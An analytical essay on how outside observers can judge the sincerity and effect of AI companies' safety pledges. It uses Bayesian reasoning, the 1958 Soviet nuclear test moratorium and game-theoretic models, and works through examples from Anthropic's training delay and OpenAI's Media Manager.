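Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, questions whether observers should concentrate on formal commitments. Every company wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following it. Observers may also learn little about a company from its ethical principles, even if the people who wrote them are sincere, because other people decide what the company builds and sells.

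Rosenstock suggests looking for general signs of trustworthiness in everything a company visibly does. The best signs are hard to fake. A gazelle that sees a predator may jump high into the air, which shows it would be hard to catch, because a weak gazelle could not jump that high. Bright colours are a less reliable sign that a frog is poisonous, because harmless frogs can evolve them too.

OpenAI promised its safety team computing power but reportedly refused the team's requests for chips. The refusals are better evidence of the company's priorities than the promise. Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use, however, is evidence that a company can keep its limits. Several defence contractors then began switching to other AI providers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

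Rosenstock also draws on the philosopher Karen Jones, who holds that a trustworthy party is competent and treats someone's reliance on it as a compelling reason to act. OpenAI knew that artists were counting on Media Manager, its promised tool for keeping their work out of training data. A former employee's remark that the tool was not a priority suggests that OpenAI did not treat the artists' reliance as a compelling reason to build it.

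A company's conduct is imperfect evidence too, because companies control most of what outsiders see. The public learned about the refused chips only because insiders talked. Conduct also becomes less informative once companies know observers reward it. Rosenstock gives the example of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them.

Informal assurances are weaker evidence than conduct or written pledges. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic, claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Without a published text, nobody can establish exactly what the leaders promised or when they stopped meaning it.

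### The discount as arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns these considerations into a number. It uses odds, which compare the chance that a company is sincere with the chance that it is self-serving:

odds of sincerity after the pledge = odds before the pledge × (chance that a sincere company would make this pledge now ÷ chance that a self-serving company would)

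Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as self-serving. If 60% of sincere companies and 40% of self-serving ones would make a pledge that requires little sacrifice, making it raises the odds of sincerity to 1.5 to 1 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), or a 60% chance. A pledge that requires a large sacrifice might attract only 40% of sincere companies but 5% of self-serving ones. Making that pledge would raise the odds to 8 to 1 (0.4 ÷ 0.05), or an 89% chance.

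The starting odds matter too. An observer who begins at 20% would move to 27% after the pledge that gives up little and 67% after the one that gives up a lot. The observer can reasonably base the starting odds on the history of the company and of the people who run it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Dario Amodei led the team that built GPT-2 and that Jack Clark argued publicly for withholding it. Both later helped found Anthropic, which withheld Mythos seven years after GPT-2. This history makes it less likely that they invented their concern to suit Anthropic's position in 2026, though they could also have learned from GPT-2 how much attention a withheld model attracts.

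A lead justifies a larger discount only if it makes the pledge relatively more attractive to self-serving companies than to others. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

| Position of the company | Chance that a sincere company makes the pledge | Chance that a self-serving company makes it | Ratio | Chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
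| Ahead, and the lead doubles both chances | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Ahead, and the lead mainly tempts self-serving companies | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 57% |
| Ahead, and the lead mainly frees sincere companies to act | 60% | 12% | 5 | 83% |

An observer should discount a leader's pledge to follow a standard it already meets more than a pledge to delay its own model while rivals continue. A self-serving leader will be tempted to make the first pledge if the standard could become law for everyone else. It has much less reason to delay its model, but a sincere company may be able to do so for the first time once it has a lead.

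The formula also helps to locate disagreements. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, emphasises that Anthropic's valuation rose after it called Mythos too dangerous to release. If Anthropic expected withholding the model to attract investors, a self-serving company might well have withheld it too, and the figures in the third row would be about right. An observer who thinks Anthropic expected to lose more in sales than it gained in publicity would use a ratio closer to 8. These two views differ on what Anthropic expected in April, which internal documents could help to settle.

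These probabilities are judgements, and they sort companies into two types although most have mixed motives. An observer can also easily count the same evidence twice. Three pledges that demand little of a company would raise the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 77% if each were independent evidence. But if one public relations team wrote all three for the same hearing, they provide little more evidence than one.

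A company's silence is weaker evidence of whether it is sincere than a costly pledge is. In the costly pledge example, 60% of sincere companies and 95% of self-serving ones stay silent, so silence lowers the chance that a company is sincere only from 50% to 39%.

### Sincerity and effect

An observer can estimate what a promise will achieve, whatever the motive behind it, by multiplying the size of the limit by the chance that the company will keep it. A promise to wait six weeks with a 90% chance of being kept is worth 5.4 weeks of delay on average, while a promise to wait 26 weeks with a 10% chance is worth 2.6. The second promise is more than four times as long but worth about half as much, and it would need a 21% chance of being kept to match the first.

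This calculation assumes that a broken promise produces no delay. It also measures the limit itself, and the limit's effect on safety may be different. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Checking a company's conduct can do more good than finding out its motives. Suppose a sincere company keeps a six-week promise 90% of the time and a self-serving one 20% of the time. If the chance of sincerity is 60%, the promise is worth 3.7 weeks on average. Evidence that raises the chance of sincerity to 89% increases this to 4.9 weeks. An inspector who makes self-serving companies keep the promise 80% of the time increases it to 5.2 weeks, even if the chance of sincerity stays at 60%.

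### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

The difference between a pledge's sincerity and its effect mattered in 1958. On March 31 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. All three countries had tested heavily in the 1950s, and fallout had caused worldwide alarm. The Soviet Union was not clearly ahead in nuclear weapons, but its pledge came late, just after it had finished a large series of tests.

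Western governments noticed the timing of the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. The United States called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre, and the French newspaper *Le Figaro* objected that it came without any means of control, according to a press report of April 2 in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. President Eisenhower (1958) wrote in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that the Soviet Union had made its promise "in bold headlines" and added an exception "in small type" that would allow it to test again if the United States went ahead with a series it had already announced.

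The discount was reasonable. Even a government that cared only about its image would have gained from stopping then, since it had its test results and its rival was about to begin its own tests. If 50% of sincere governments and 40% of self-serving ones would have made the announcement, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, which would raise an observer's belief in Soviet sincerity from 50% to 56%, or from 10% to 12%.

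American officials were thinking about propaganda too. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1954 meeting in which Eisenhower said that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that when he discussed his reply to Khrushchev in April 1958, he liked a proposal for a United Nations conference because it might "make Khrushchev squirm". He left the proposal out of the letter. An observer who discounts a rival's pledge often has an interest in doing so, and the same is true of AI companies that judge one another.

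The halt still put Washington under political pressure, and TIME reported that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles conceded it was at least a propaganda success. In his letter, Eisenhower proposed that technical experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban, a more useful step than a declaration of good faith.

The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on October 31, if the Soviet Union and Britain stopped too.

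All three countries hurried to test before the October 31 deadline. The Soviet Union resumed testing in late September, after the American series had gone ahead, ending a unilateral halt of about six months. It kept testing for a few days after the deadline. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that this freed the United States from its offer but that the country would keep to the suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests soon stopped, and none of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

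At the time, officials disagreed about how the balance of power affected Soviet intentions. TIME reported that Dulles passed on a theory that Soviet scientists had lost interest in a suspension because they had learned in Geneva that they were well behind. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness. A country or company that is behind may resist verification to hide its weakness, even if it intends to keep its promise.

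The moratorium ended on September 1, 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev and Kennedy had both been under pressure from their militaries. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Negotiators had spent years arguing about how to detect secret tests, but the Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, so better monitoring would not have prevented it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it allowed underground tests, which they used to keep developing weapons.

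Western governments were right to doubt Soviet motives, but their best response to the offer was still to ask for verification and match the limit while it lasted.

### Six questions about a pledge

The theory and the test moratorium suggest six questions for judging an AI company's pledge. The table applies them to Anthropic's November 2026 decision to delay training its next model and to OpenAI's May 2024 promise to build Media Manager.

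| Question | Anthropic's six-week delay | OpenAI's Media Manager |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost now? | Possible sales and time, although research continues | Some engineering work |
| Who can verify it? | Evaluators inside the company, if Anthropic gives them enough access | Anyone, but only once the tool is due |
| Who can revoke it? | Anthropic, though it has only a few weeks in which to change its mind | OpenAI, by letting the deadline pass |
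| Does it bind rivals more? | No, it binds only Anthropic | No, but a similar legal requirement could burden newcomers |
| Does it touch the advantage already gained? | Yes, it uses up part of any lead, although existing models stay on sale | No, OpenAI keeps the models it has already trained |
| What happens if the lead disappears? | Little changes, since OpenAI had already caught up in public rankings | The promise may become even less of a priority |

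Anthropic's delay is the stronger pledge mainly because it is short and started immediately. Suppose 30% of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would have made this pledge, and 10% of self-serving ones. An observer who began with even odds would then put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at 75%. Someone who thinks the delay was partly a way to win favourable laws might raise the figure for self-serving companies to 20%, which lowers the chance of sincerity to 60%. The delay was still under way in early December, so an observer can revise the estimate in January if the evaluators report on it.

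Announcing Media Manager was weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because the announcement helped the company whether or not it meant the pledge. If 60% of sincere companies and 50% of self-serving ones would have announced it, the chance that OpenAI was sincere rises only from 50% to 55%. OpenAI then missed its deadline. Recognising copied works is hard, so perhaps 40% of sincere companies would have missed it, compared with 90% of self-serving ones. That would lower the chance that OpenAI was sincere to 35%.

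For a pledge to delay briefly, verification matters more than the right to revoke, because the company has little time to change its mind. The right to revoke matters most when a company promises what it will do once it builds a much more powerful model. Anthropic, for example, changed its 2023 promise to pause before that promise had ever required a pause.

### Does discounting discourage restraint?

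If outsiders distrust every limit that a leading company adopts, the company gains no reputation by adopting one. In the earlier example, a sincere leader lost $5 million for each week of delay and would wait up to 20 weeks for a reputation worth $100 million. If scepticism cut that reputation's value to $30 million, the company would wait at most six weeks. If nobody gave it credit, it would not wait at all, unless it valued the delay enough to bear the whole cost.

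A model by Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor supports the objection. In it, players who have betrayed a partner can apologise and promise to cooperate. Cooperation can spread if apologies lower the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake, but only if some players accept them and risk being exploited. If all players were complete sceptics, they would never learn which apologies were sincere.

Generous credit, however, also attracts companies that do not mean what they promise. A self-serving leader in the example loses $10 million for each week it waits, so it would wait up to ten weeks for a reputation worth $100 million but only three for one worth $30 million. If observers are sceptical, they can therefore learn more from a short delay, but they will see fewer long ones.

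Outsiders can reduce this problem by giving credit as the company keeps its pledge. Suppose they give a leader the full $100 million in reputation when it announces a six-week delay. A self-serving company could stop after one week, having lost $10 million, and keep the reputation if nobody noticed. If the company instead earns about $17 million in reputation for each week that evaluators confirm, even a self-serving one gains by waiting all six weeks. Outsiders would then get the delay without having to know the company's motives.

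In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a related way of rewarding kept promises. Their model resembles the race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. If the risky approach is 1.5 times as fast as the safe one, the two developers do better overall by taking risks when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, competition already leads them to work safely. Between these figures, both would be better off working safely, but competition pushes them to take risks.

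Punishing all risk-taking helps when the risk is in the middle range, but it can hold back useful work when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise each other to work safely, and punished only those who broke the promise. This increased safety in the middle range without holding back as much useful work at low risk. It works partly because the cautious developers work safely only with partners who also commit, so refusing to promise puts a developer at a disadvantage even without punishment.

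This is a reason for outside observers to judge a company more harshly for breaking a promise than for never making one. The model is less useful for deciding how much risk to accept, because it includes only the developers' gains and losses. The risk of a disaster that harms everyone else would justify limits even on companies that had promised nothing.

Giving companies credit for keeping promises works best when a pledge can be checked every few weeks. It works poorly for Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous work if it is clearly in the lead, because that promise may go untested for years and then matter enormously. Until it is tested, outsiders can give credit for preparations that would make the promise easier to enforce, such as letting independent evaluators judge whether the company is ahead.
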